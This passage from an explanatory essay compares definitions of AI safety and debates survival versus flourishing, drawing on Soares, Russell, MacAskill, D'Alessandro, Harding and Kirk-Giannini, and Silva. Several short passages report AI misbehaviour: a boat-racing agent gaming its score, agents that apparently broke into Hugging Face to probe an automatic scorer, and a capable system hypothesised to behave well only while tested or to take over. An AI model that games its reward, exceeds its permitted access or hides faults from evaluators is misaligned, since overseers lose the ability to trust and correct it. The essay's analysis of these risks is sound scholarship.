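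Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when the state depends less on its taxpayers. Several Gulf monarchies have treated their citizens generously while giving them little say in government, which looks a lot like relative disempowerment. But no country has yet been able to do without its people altogether. Even Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army.

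The objection is strongest if the damage becomes obvious while people still have wages to withhold and governments still need them. In the relative version, incomes rise for years and few people have a reason to complain until they no longer have the power to change anything, so the objection is weakest there.

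## What would count as an excellent outcome

People who agree about the dangers of smarter-than-human AI disagree about what a good outcome would be. For example, people could survive and live comfortably on a basic income, perhaps richer than their parents were, but lose all say in how the world runs. They would have escaped the disaster that most safety researchers work to prevent, but deciding whether AI had turned out well for them requires an idea of a good outcome as well as a bad one.

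Engineers usually call a system safe if it is free of unacceptable risk. A lift inspector, for example, can certify a lift without considering what people do in the offices it serves. Under the two-sided definition, AI safety also has to consider how good the outcomes of AI are.

### When a mediocre future is a disaster

The two halves of the definition overlap, because an existential catastrophe can be either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A poor future can therefore be an existential catastrophe if nobody can ever improve it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a superintelligence that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as we have conserved giant pandas. The philosopher Will MacAskill complains that people easily confuse existential risk with extinction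 risk, and so overlook cases like this.

It is less clear how poor a future has to be to count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose AI locks in a world with 10% of the value that people could have achieved. This is a catastrophe by the usual definition, because most of the potential is lost. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) draws the line much lower, at futures within 0.1 percentage points of zero, the value of extinction. The same world is well above that line. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this world, and on how good it was, and still disagree about whether AI safety had failed.

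### Survival first

Soares has a very low standard for the word "safe". In 2022 he wrote that he would call an AGI safe if, once deployed, it had at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was following Yudkowsky, who thinks that nearly all the difficulty is in getting the chance that everyone dies below 100%. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," Yudkowsky wrote. He did not consider trolley problems, the moral puzzles about whom to sacrifice, an interesting part of the task.

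The bar is low because Soares expects the first half of the work to be the harder half. He compares it to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. If you run the circuit about 13,500 times independently and take the majority answer, it will be right 99% of the time. He thinks a team that got the risk from a powerful AGI down to 50% would similarly probably know enough to get it much lower. The comparison may be too hopeful, because repetition helps only when the errors are independent, and the remaining risk might come from one misunderstanding that affects every version of the system.

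Soares also requires the AGI to be useful, meaning capable enough to end the period in which somebody else could destroy the world with a worse AGI. This makes his standard much harder to meet than it sounds. Developers can already build systems that won't destroy the world, but that isn't enough to meet it.

He describes the goal as using AI to produce nearly the best long-term outcomes possible, not just survival. He thinks humanity must build superintelligence eventually, and he rejects the idea that people should never take risks even when the benefits clearly outweigh them. He would drop the label "AI safety" if it made people mistake safety for the real goal. He still puts survival first because he expects humanity to destroy itself with misaligned AGI before it can do anything better.

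### Benefit as part of the goal

Other researchers include benefit in the goal itself. In January 2017, AI researchers and others gathered by the Future of Life Institute at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, drew up 23 principles. The first is that AI research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The last is that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

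In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes designing machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

The uncertainty makes such a machine safer. Suppose a household robot is considering whether to rebuild its owner's kitchen. It estimates a 60% chance that she would like the result, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, worth minus 20. Going ahead has an expected value of minus 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Proposing the plan and letting her veto it has an expected value of 6, because she will let the robot go ahead if she would like the result and stop it if she would hate it. As long as the robot is unsure and its owner knows what she wants, the robot does best by leaving her in control.

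Russell therefore derives safety from the aim of benefiting people, while Soares treats safety as a step toward that aim. Russell's design is weakest where it relies on the owner. If she is often wrong about what she wants, a clever robot has less reason to consult her. And if two owners disagree about the kitchen, an instruction to satisfy human preferences doesn't settle whom to please.

### The case for better futures

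In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that people who care about the long-run future have focused too much on survival. He thinks improving the future we get if we survive is roughly as high a priority, and may be more important.

MacAskill calculates the value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives this century by the share of the best achievable value that it can expect if it does. If the chance of survival is 80% and the share is 10%, which he says are close to his own views, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, where 1 is the best achievable. Making survival certain raises this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. Doubling the share without changing the risk raises it to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Increasing the share from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the 20% risk.

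A share of 10% seems very low for a world without a catastrophe. MacAskill thinks people aim too low because they imagine the present with its worst faults removed. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that announced his essays, he describes Cockaigne, a mythical medieval land where everyone stayed young and ate as much as they liked. He says medieval peasants would probably think today's rich countries were Cockaigne, yet these countries are far from perfect. What looks like utopia to us might also be a small fraction of what is possible, and a society could miss most of the rest through a moral mistake it never noticed.

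The result depends heavily on the starting figures. The table shows how much value solving each problem completely would add. MacAskill uses the figures in the top two rows, and the other two are for comparison.

| Chance of survival | Share of best value | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the full share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
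| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.045 |

Whichever number is lower is the bigger problem. With a share of 10%, MacAskill's point about scale holds as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 90%, as he told a critic who thought he needed it to be below 10%. MIRI's research leadership estimates that chance at above 90%, which is roughly the situation in the bottom row. Much of the disagreement between Soares and MacAskill comes from their forecasts of catastrophe, since both want the future to be nearly as good as it can be.

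The third row describes someone who thinks a world without a catastrophe would probably already be very good. *Beyond Existential Risk* sketches a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. The paper acknowledges that, by common sense, this world has a large part of the value any future could have. Hardly anyone would swap it for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Anyone who trusts that intuition should put the share for such a world well above 10%. MacAskill thinks the best futures could be so much better that common-sense utopia would be near the bottom of the scale. The disagreement is about whether value keeps growing as a civilisation gets larger and better, or levels off once everybody is thriving.

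### What the multiplication leaves out

Forethought's model needs a scale with a fixed top and bottom. The top is a best feasible future, defined as one better than 99.99% of the futures a person thinks possible, so it depends on that person's imagination. The share is also a guess. MacAskill used to put it below 1%. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he raised it to nearly 10% after hearing new arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them. With an 80% chance of survival, a share of 1% would make the shortfall in quality about 400 times as large a problem as the risk to survival, instead of 36 times.

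Survival and quality may also be correlated. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the share is 19%. In the badly run world, the risk is 38% and the share is 1%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but 95% of the risk is in the badly run world, so people who prevent a catastrophe have probably saved a world where the share is only 1%. Removing all the risk then adds only 0.0038 to expected value, about a fifth of the 0.02 in the simple calculation.

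The link could also favour work on survival. A critic replying to MacAskill's post expects that solving alignment would probably also bring a nearly ideal future, because most humans in charge of a superintelligence would choose flourishing if they had long enough to think about it. On this view, the share is already high once people survive, and alignment research raises both that share and the chance of survival. Another reader answered that people have very different ideas of an ideal world, and that alignment researchers are putting off the question of whose idea a system will follow.

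Forethought assumes that the expected future is worth having. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* objects that people could easily produce a future worse than nothing, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife through space or by mistreating digital minds (conscious software). If the future, given survival, were worth minus 10% of the best achievable one, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% would lower its expected value from minus 8% to minus 10%. Near misses in alignment raise the same worry. MacAskill agrees that such risks are serious and might be the top priority under some values, but his essays are mostly about making good futures better.

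Forethought also holds the chance of surviving later centuries fixed. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe when they ignore the risks that remain afterwards. If humanity will probably die out next century anyway, saving it this century achieves less. Later risks lower the value of survival work and quality work in the same proportion, so they don't affect MacAskill's comparison between the two, but they weaken the case for putting either ahead of helping people now.

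MacAskill says the weakest point in his argument is whether anyone can improve the long-run future at all. A single company can invest in alignment research, and a single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but giving AI systems legal rights or sharing out the resources of space would take laws and probably treaties, which some people would oppose out of self-interest. Superintelligence might also arrive before this work had any effect. MacAskill replies that AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade ago, until people worked on it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter wasn't convinced and asked whether anyone was safer now. The question is fair because a field can grow a great deal without reducing the danger.

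Even if people can change the distant future, they may not be able to tell whether they are improving it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives the example of a space treaty signed today, which might prevent people from adopting a better one that a superintelligence could help them write. MacAskill's preference for keeping options open partly answers this objection, because a bad treaty does less damage if it expires unless renewed.

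### When survival and quality conflict

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok": when acting for the good of all, maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests the rule with an imaginary choice. In this scenario, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk but would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%, because it would be more authoritarian and leave less room for different cultures. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice. But refusing it has the higher expected value, at 99% of what the future would otherwise be worth, compared with 95% for accepting it.

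The rule would be good advice if almost every possible future were either excellent or worthless, since avoiding the worthless ones would then be nearly all that mattered. Bostrom suggested that many good-enough civilisations might improve until they approached the best one. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind. His society could then remain at any level between the worst and the best.

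Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, raised two good objections. The first is that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, and showing that a rule sometimes gives the wrong answer doesn't show that people would do better with another. The second is that the rule is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but agreeing on which values should shape it afterwards would be much harder. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), another commenter similarly argued that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition than trying to change the direction of the future, which makes it easier to achieve but also more likely that other people will do it anyway. MacAskill accepted this way of putting it.

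### Excellent for whom?

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". If a thirsty man reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, a machine that followed his better-informed wish would stop him. Yudkowsky's machine would work out such wishes for everyone, acting where they agreed and holding back where they conflicted.

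Nobody knows how to carry out that calculation, and its result might depend on which facts people learned first or who they spent time with while they reflected. Well-informed people might also still disagree about religion or liberty, which would leave the machine little to act on. And if a machine overruled people's actual wishes because it had calculated wiser ones, they would have trouble telling whether it had malfunctioned.

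Pluralists try to avoid choosing one set of values. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. MacAskill calls a similar idea "viatopia", a state of society that can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful deliberation before major decisions. He says that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best future looks like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

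An agreement among all living people could still be terrible for animals. People kill tens of billions of farmed animals a year, and most voters tolerate it. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the animals' interests would count only to the extent that better-informed humans came to care about them. The common-sense utopia in *Beyond Existential Risk* has minimal suffering among animals and "non-biological beings", so its inhabitants must have agreed on how much that suffering matters, which people still dispute.

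AI systems may have interests, and there could be enormous numbers of them. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill points out that the Sun produces about two billion times the energy that reaches the Earth. Digital beings could use much of it, so he expects over a billion of them for every wild animal, even if none ever leaves the solar system. If they can suffer, their lives would matter more to the value of the future than everything else combined. But if they could all vote, they would outvote humans in every election from the start. A reader raised this as an objection to giving them rights, since a measure meant to protect one group could disempower another. Someone else answered that a world full of happy digital beings is a flourishing one, whoever governs it.

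Philosophers disagree about what counts as an excellent outcome, and better engineering won't settle the question. Peter Singer, asked about aliens who would be happier on Earth than humans are, said he would not side with humans just because he is human. Bernard Williams thought humans would be right to resist even wiser and fairer aliens.

### Safe machines and moral machines

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI can be safe or morally aligned without being both. He calls an AI safe if its behaviour doesn't "unduly" harm or endanger humans, and morally aligned if rules with a reasonable claim to be moral largely guide what it does. A dishonest, abusive chatbot is safe but not moral if only a few researchers can talk to it and they ignore its insults. A machine that always acts for the greatest total good might be moral by its own theory,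 yet sacrifice many human test subjects to find a cure.

D'Alessandro's definition needs the word "unduly" because almost anything a machine does will inconvenience somebody. Sometimes every available option does harm, and a machine that chose the least harmful one could still be safe. D'Alessandro leaves open where undue harm begins, and says only that other sentient beings "perhaps" count. A system that ran a factory farm efficiently and never hurt a human would be very unsafe if animals count, but safe otherwise.

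D'Alessandro argues that deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, doesn't guarantee a safe machine, even though many of its rules forbid harm. For example, some philosophers hold that having a child is wrong because it exposes somebody to serious harm without their consent. A powerful machine that took this principle seriously might try to stop human reproduction. If it succeeded, it would wipe out humanity without breaking its rule against killing.

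Adding a strict ban on harm doesn't easily solve this. A machine that may never risk killing someone can do almost nothing, since nearly every action carries some tiny risk. If its designers allow risks below some threshold, they still have to tell it what to do when every option is above the threshold. It must judge a thousand deaths to be better than extinction, and a flat prohibition gives it no way to compare them.

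D'Alessandro would put safety first where it conflicts with morality over a possible catastrophe. His best reason is that extinction is permanent, while people can usually undo a precaution. Before trusting a machine that proposed something drastic on moral grounds, people would have to be sure that they had chosen the right principles, that training had instilled them, that the machine could apply them correctly, and that it could approximate the answer when a case was too hard to work out. Someone who was 90% sure of each, assuming the ones before it held, would be only about 66% sure of all four. If the machine threatened to end humanity, it would be at least as reasonable to suspect a fault in the machine as in one's own morals.

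He adds that people have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on finding the true morality. Even if there is no true morality, people would still have their own plans and their loyalty to one another. Bostrom considered a world in which only pleasure mattered and a machine could turn all human matter into pleasure. He would still have set aside a small part of the universe for people, even if that somewhat reduced the total value.

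D'Alessandro doesn't claim that safety always outweighs other considerations. An AI that killed five people to perfect a technology that would greatly improve human life would be unsafe by many reasonable standards, but he doesn't think it follows that nobody should build it. His argument supports a policy of putting survival first for as long as people are unsure of their values and their machines. It doesn't support aiming only for survival, because a safe machine serving a cruel or careless society could help make that society permanent.

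### Is excellence too much to ask of a field?

MacAskill's list of neglected work includes deep space governance, legal rights for AI systems, prevention of AI-enabled coups, and the use of AI to improve collective decisions. If all of this counts as AI safety, critics of a positive goal for the field can fairly ask what work it excludes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception avoids this problem by leaving work on flourishing out of the field.

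A field's goal is rarely enough to define what belongs in it. Sewer engineers improve people's health, for example, but they don't practice medicine. Under the two-sided definition, work counts as AI safety only if it affects what smarter-than-human AI does. A lawyer who drafts rules for dividing up asteroids doesn't qualify just because the rules would make the world better, though she might if they governed AI systems that mined the asteroids. The field is still very large, but having a limit makes it easier to manage.

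The objection that "excellent" hides a political ideal is harder to answer. A libertarian and a socialist could agree on what a pandemic is and still disagree about what an excellent society is. If an AI company says it is working towards an excellent future, someone there has to decide what that means. MacAskill acknowledges that some utopian movements of the twentieth century did great harm, and viatopia is partly his attempt to avoid repeating it. But tolerance of many moral views and open-ended deliberation are also political ideals, and many governments reject them.

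Leaving "excellent" out of the definition wouldn't make it apolitical, because deciding what counts as a "disaster" also takes political judgment. Whether a stable world dictatorship that fed everybody would be an existential catastrophe, for example, depends on how much one thinks people could have achieved without it. Extinction is the least controversial disaster, which is one reason Critch and Krueger restricted their research agenda to it.

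Those who defend a positive goal reply that if the only goal were to keep smarter-than-human AI from causing a disaster, the simplest way to meet it would be never to build any. Soares worries about a smaller version of this, in which researchers build a harmless but useless system and claim to have solved the problem.

Preventing disaster by not building smarter-than-human AI would require everyone to abstain and somebody to enforce it, because one company's abstaining doesn't prevent a disaster at another. Many people who fear extinction would gladly accept such a ban for a few decades. A permanent ban, however, would give up benefits that don't count when the only goal is to avoid disaster, such as cures that AI might have found. If existential risk is defined broadly, the ban could itself be a permanent loss of potential.

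The reply therefore shows that the field needs some positive goal, but not that the goal must be an excellent outcome. A company that wanted to cure cancer without killing anybody would have a positive goal, and could pursue it for years without a theory of the best achievable future. It would need such a theory only if its AI were going to determine the future permanently.

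## Which systems and harms count: the rival definitions

Most rivals of the two-sided definition include no positive goal. They define AI safety as preventing harm, but they differ on which harms and which systems count, and on whether the methods matter too.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three such definitions in *What Is AI Safety?* and defend the widest. They argue that the choice matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians listen to, so a badly drawn boundary could leave people less safe.

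### Three conceptions

Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The harm can be of any size and occur at any time, and the research can use any method. The definition therefore covers a study of face-recognition software that misidentifies Black women, a filter that blocks requests for bomb-making instructions, and a philosophical paper on whether machines would seek power.

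The Safety Conception still excludes a good deal of research on AI and values. It leaves out questions about power, such as whether a company has any legitimate authority to decide who gets a loan, and questions about justice, such as how to compensate people whom a program has wronged. A rejected applicant may also want an explanation so that she can contest the decision, but giving her one needn't prevent any future harm. Research on using AI to help people flourish is outside the field too. However, a project with several purposes can belong to both AI safety and another field.

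The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety entirely or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They cite, among other examples, a 2024 paper in which David Dalrymple and colleagues describe the AI safety problem as the claim that sufficiently advanced AI may threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. This conception is the closest of the three to the two-sided definition, but it has no positive goal. It also covers catastrophes well short of extinction, which a future system could cause without being smarter than humans.

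The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to limit the harm from engineered systems such as aircraft and power stations. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and look for ways to reduce the total risk. Many people think AI developers should learn from them, which is compatible with any definition of AI safety, but the Engineering Conception counts work as AI safety only if it uses these methods. It therefore excludes Bostrom's work on the orthogonality thesis, most moral philosophy, and proposals to license companies that train very large models.

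### What people say and what they count

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, yet in practice push subjects such as bias and privacy to the margins. Philosophers distinguish between a person's "manifest" concept, the one he believes he is applying, and his "operative" concept, the one that actually guides his decisions. For example, a restaurant manager may say that any neat clothes satisfy the dress code but turn away everyone in trainers. His manifest concept is neatness, and his operative concept is something stricter.

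Kirk-Giannini himself co-wrote an example of the gap. In a review article in *Artificial Intelligence*, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as a field that mitigates the harms of AI systems. The research they review includes giving machines human values, supervising systems more capable than their designers, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction). They reasonably chose the topics to which philosophers can contribute most, but a reader who inferred the field's boundary from their list would probably draw it too narrowly.

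Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for the same gap in 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify the papers as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Of the 2,182 papers classified as safety, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject.

The method partly explains that result. The instructions allowed each paper only one class and listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias was very unlikely to be classed as safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also sorts papers by preset definitions, which put interpretability and catastrophic risk under safety and biased hiring under ethics. How researchers describe their own work is better evidence. Silva identified 254 papers that focused on race, whatever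 their class, and only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm.

AI companies draw a similar line. Many publish frameworks that specify which dangerous model abilities would require them to add safeguards or stop. According to Silva, these documents concentrate on cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two exceptions are the chip maker Nvidia, which has an ethics committee review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the AI company Cohere, which includes discriminatory results of ordinary use.

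So Harding and Kirk-Giannini are probably right that many people apply a narrower concept than the one they profess. But this narrower concept isn't quite the Catastrophic Conception, because companies test whether the models they already have can help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

### The argument for the widest definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, and judge each candidate by how well it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and how well it helps to reduce harm from AI.

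Those typical projects look very different from one another. One person writes about whether any intelligent agent would have a reason to seek power, while another trains software to detect unusual inputs. Their shared aim of preventing harm explains why both belong to the field. The Catastrophic Conception would arbitrarily exclude much of the field's work, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophes. The Engineering Conception would include the work on detecting unusual inputs but exclude the philosophical work on power-seeking.

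A narrow definition can also hide a common cause. A language model writes both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that any definition narrower than theirs would lose such connections, and that any wider one would add unrelated projects.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm from AI they are expected to prevent, and lets governments consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The second ranks projects the same way but counts only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third counts all harm but accepts only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first to do best, because the other two will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more harm than those they chose.

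They also answer the worry that the first community would neglect catastrophes. It would put catastrophes first if work on them prevented the most harm, but not automatically. They suspect it doesn't, and if they are right, a community that always put catastrophes first would leave people less safe.

### Priorities and boundaries

The comparison of the three communities supports the Safety Conception less than it seems to. The first community does best because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by the harm they prevent, and no restriction can improve on a perfect ranking. But adopting the Safety Conception doesn't give a real community that ranking. Its members could still choose whatever projects were fashionable or easy to publish.

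Ranking work by priority is also different from dividing it into fields. An emergency department treats the most urgent patients first, but the hospital still has a cardiology department because urgency doesn't determine what expertise a patient needs. Someone could likewise accept that society should rank all work on AI by the harm it prevents and still want separate fields to do it.

The second purpose also favours the Safety Conception from the start. If the concept is meant to reduce harm from AI, a concept that covers all such harm will look best. If it were meant to reduce early deaths from any cause, the same reasoning would count against having a field of AI safety at all, since its members don't work on malaria. If it were meant to ensure human survival, the reasoning would favour something close to the Catastrophic Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can fairly say that most people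 in the field claim to care about harm from AI in general. That is a good argument against anyone who makes the claim, but not against someone who only ever set out to prevent extinction.

Even a community that sincerely tried to rank projects by the harm they prevent would struggle to do so. Suppose one project improves the brakes of self-driving cars and should save 1,000 lives, while another slightly lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people. The second project saves 8,000 lives on average if it lowers that chance by one in a million, but only 80 if it lowers it by one in a hundred million, so it could rank well above or well below the brakes. Nobody can measure such small changes in a probability, so the ranking depends on guesswork. In practice, people will follow customs about what belongs in the field when making many of the choices that the ranking was supposed to settle.

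The Safety Conception also classifies projects by their aims, which may differ from their effects. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini discusses the philosopher Inchul Yum's argument that progress in alignment could increase the risk from AI by making misuse easier. Kirk-Giannini is sceptical, but if Yum were right, alignment research would still be AI safety research under the Safety Conception, because it aims to reduce harm. A community that ranked projects by harm prevented would rank it last. So the fact that a project counts as AI safety research doesn't establish whether it deserves support.

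### Could specialists prevent more harm?

In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison, the second community ignores everyday harms and nobody else works on them. But a field that leaves out those harms does no damage if another field handles them. The relevant comparison is between one combined field and two specialised fields with the same total number of people.

Combining the two fields would leave researchers less time for research. Suppose a specialist spends one day a week keeping up with her own literature and four days on research. If she had to follow a second literature of the same size, she would have three days left for research. Combining the fields would be worthwhile only if what she learned made each of those days at least a third more productive.

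Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest that people who work on toxic language should follow interpretability research, and that people who study deception by AI systems should learn from work on misinformation. These suggestions are sensible, and a little reading across the boundary could easily be worth the time. A combined field could also keep its specialists, as medicine does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline devoted only to existential risk, under any name. The practical dispute is therefore about shared conferences, shared funding and whom governments ask for advice.

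A specialised field can prevent more harm than a general one, but only if competent people deal with what it leaves out and are listened to. When the British government removed bias from the remit of its AI institute, it said other officials dealt with the subject. That division of labour may have reduced or increased harm, depending on whether those officials had comparable money, staff and access to ministers.

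### Do lessons from present systems carry over?

No one can run an experiment on a smarter-than-human system yet. Counting an experiment on a present model as work on future catastrophes therefore assumes that the two kinds of system are similar enough for the findings to carry over.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use this premise against the Catastrophic Conception. If two teams ran the same experiment and only one added a paragraph about its importance for more capable systems, the Catastrophic Conception would count only that team's work as AI safety, even though both teams had learned the same thing. The people who add such paragraphs are mostly those who already fear a catastrophe, so the definition would in effect test researchers' beliefs.

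This is a fair complaint about gatekeeping, but people who adopt the Safety Conception still need the premise to decide what to fund, though not to decide what belongs in the field. A funder who ranks projects by the harm they prevent has to include future harm. An experiment that will help people control a superintelligence is worth far more than one that only improves this year's chatbot, so the funder has to estimate how likely an experiment's lessons are to carry over to superintelligence.

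Some problems have carried over from weak AI systems to stronger ones. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a system that had learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned points by hitting targets along the course, so it kept circling to hit the same few targets and never finished the race. Ten years later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most of them were trying to find out how an automatic scorer worked. In both cases a score stood in for what people wanted, though the systems had almost nothing else in common.

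The remedies may carry over less well. A programmer can fix the boat race by giving points for finishing. An equivalent fix is harder to identify for agents that can search the internet, attack servers and coordinate with each other.

Researchers have tried to test ways of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching. Suppose a model knows more about medicine than an ordinary person but less than a doctor. Ordinary people supervise it using a technique such as debate, in which a second copy of the model argues against the first copy's answers. A doctor then checks the results. The technique has worked if the ordinary people got the model to give answers that satisfy the doctor.

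Researchers hope the technique would also work where no expert exists. But without a doctor to mark the answers, people wouldn't find out if it had stopped working. A much more capable system might also realise it was being tested and behave well only until the test ended, which would make a good result worthless. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention other gaps, such as whether methods for supervising models that only produce text will work on other kinds of model, and whether interpretability findings will still hold if the basic design of AI systems changes.

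A safeguard that fails against a weak system will therefore probably fail against a strong one too, and learning this early is useful. Success against a weak system is much poorer evidence that the safeguard will work against a strong one, especially if it relies on a person checking the system's work.

### The case for a narrow field

The best-known argument for focusing on catastrophes is that they can be irreversible. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute in 2023 about nearer dangers such as surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that year that machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings would be "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

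Both remarks are about priorities, and a general field could accept them, so the argument for a separate field needs a further premise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini supply it themselves when they note that technical work is much easier to carry out and assess on systems that exist. If so, a general field will tend to shift towards present systems and harms. A student who needs results within three years will choose a problem with data, reviewers will prefer papers whose claims they can check, and politicians will respond to victims they can meet. Work on extinction can then dwindle even if nobody decides it is unimportant. A narrowly defined field protects that work, much as a separate budget protects flood defences in dry years.

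Another argument for focusing on extinction is that it is neglected. A carmaker whose vehicles crash faces lawsuits, recalls and bad publicity, and an employer whose software discriminates may be breaking the law. Nobody would be left to impose such penalties after extinction, so the usual incentives to prevent harm are weakest where the harm is greatest. But those incentives are also weaker for everyday harms than this argument suggests, since a woman rejected by a hiring program may never learn that a program was involved.

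In Silva's count, safety made up 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020, or about 35 papers. By 2025 it had reached 6.4%, or about 1,300 papers, and had overtaken ethics. Anyone who still calls AI safety neglected must mean only part of the field. Silva's safety category includes interpretability and misuse prevention, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the papers would help with a system smarter than its makers.

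The third argument is that such a system poses technical problems of its own. Nearly all of safety engineering assumes that the thing being tested, such as a bridge, won't hide its faults from inspectors, and that engineers can learn from the first failure. A smarter-than-human system could violate both assumptions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede part of this in their criticism of the Engineering Conception, where they say that harm from autonomous AI agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. If that is a reason to doubt that engineering methods are enough, it is also a reason for some people to work on the new problem full-time.

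Silva makes the strongest moral objection to defining the field narrowly. Drawing on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, Silva argues that the boundary of AI safety determines whose suffering people call a catastrophe and whose they call bias. A health program that refers too few Black patients for treatment can shorten many lives, but no company's framework would have required switching it off on the grounds that its victims belonged to one group. Silva regards anti-Black racism as a catastrophe already under way that has shaped whole economies and legal systems.

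The objection shows that "catastrophic" is partly a moral judgement and that people who draft frameworks should say whose judgement it is. It doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, or that preventing it would fail to protect Black people. Silva also follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the AI safety movement's ideas back to eugenics. That history may explain some of what the field overlooks, but it is poor evidence about whether the danger is real.

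Together, the arguments from drift and from distinct problems make a good case for having some institutions that work only on smarter-than-human AI. The case for giving those institutions exclusive use of the name "AI safety" is weaker, since an institution can specialise in one part of a field without denying that the other parts belong to it.

### Concept creep

Each side of this dispute accuses the other of stretching the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word has stretched in both directions.

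The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the way words for harm gradually come to cover more. One of his examples is "bullying", which psychologists in the 1970s used for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and directed at someone weaker. The word later spread to adults in offices and to messages online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because these are new kinds of case. It also spread to single or unintended acts, which he calls vertical creep because these are milder.

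To show that the meaning of "safety" has crept, Fearnley and Habli start from its definition in safety science, the study of how to keep aircraft, reactors and similar systems from hurting people. A system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. People can rarely remove all risk, so they have to decide how much is acceptable, and the answer differs between a toy and a power station. The harm has to affect human health, property or the environment. Health covers injuries, death and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Engineers also worry about a crowded display that tires and distracts a pilot, because he may crash.

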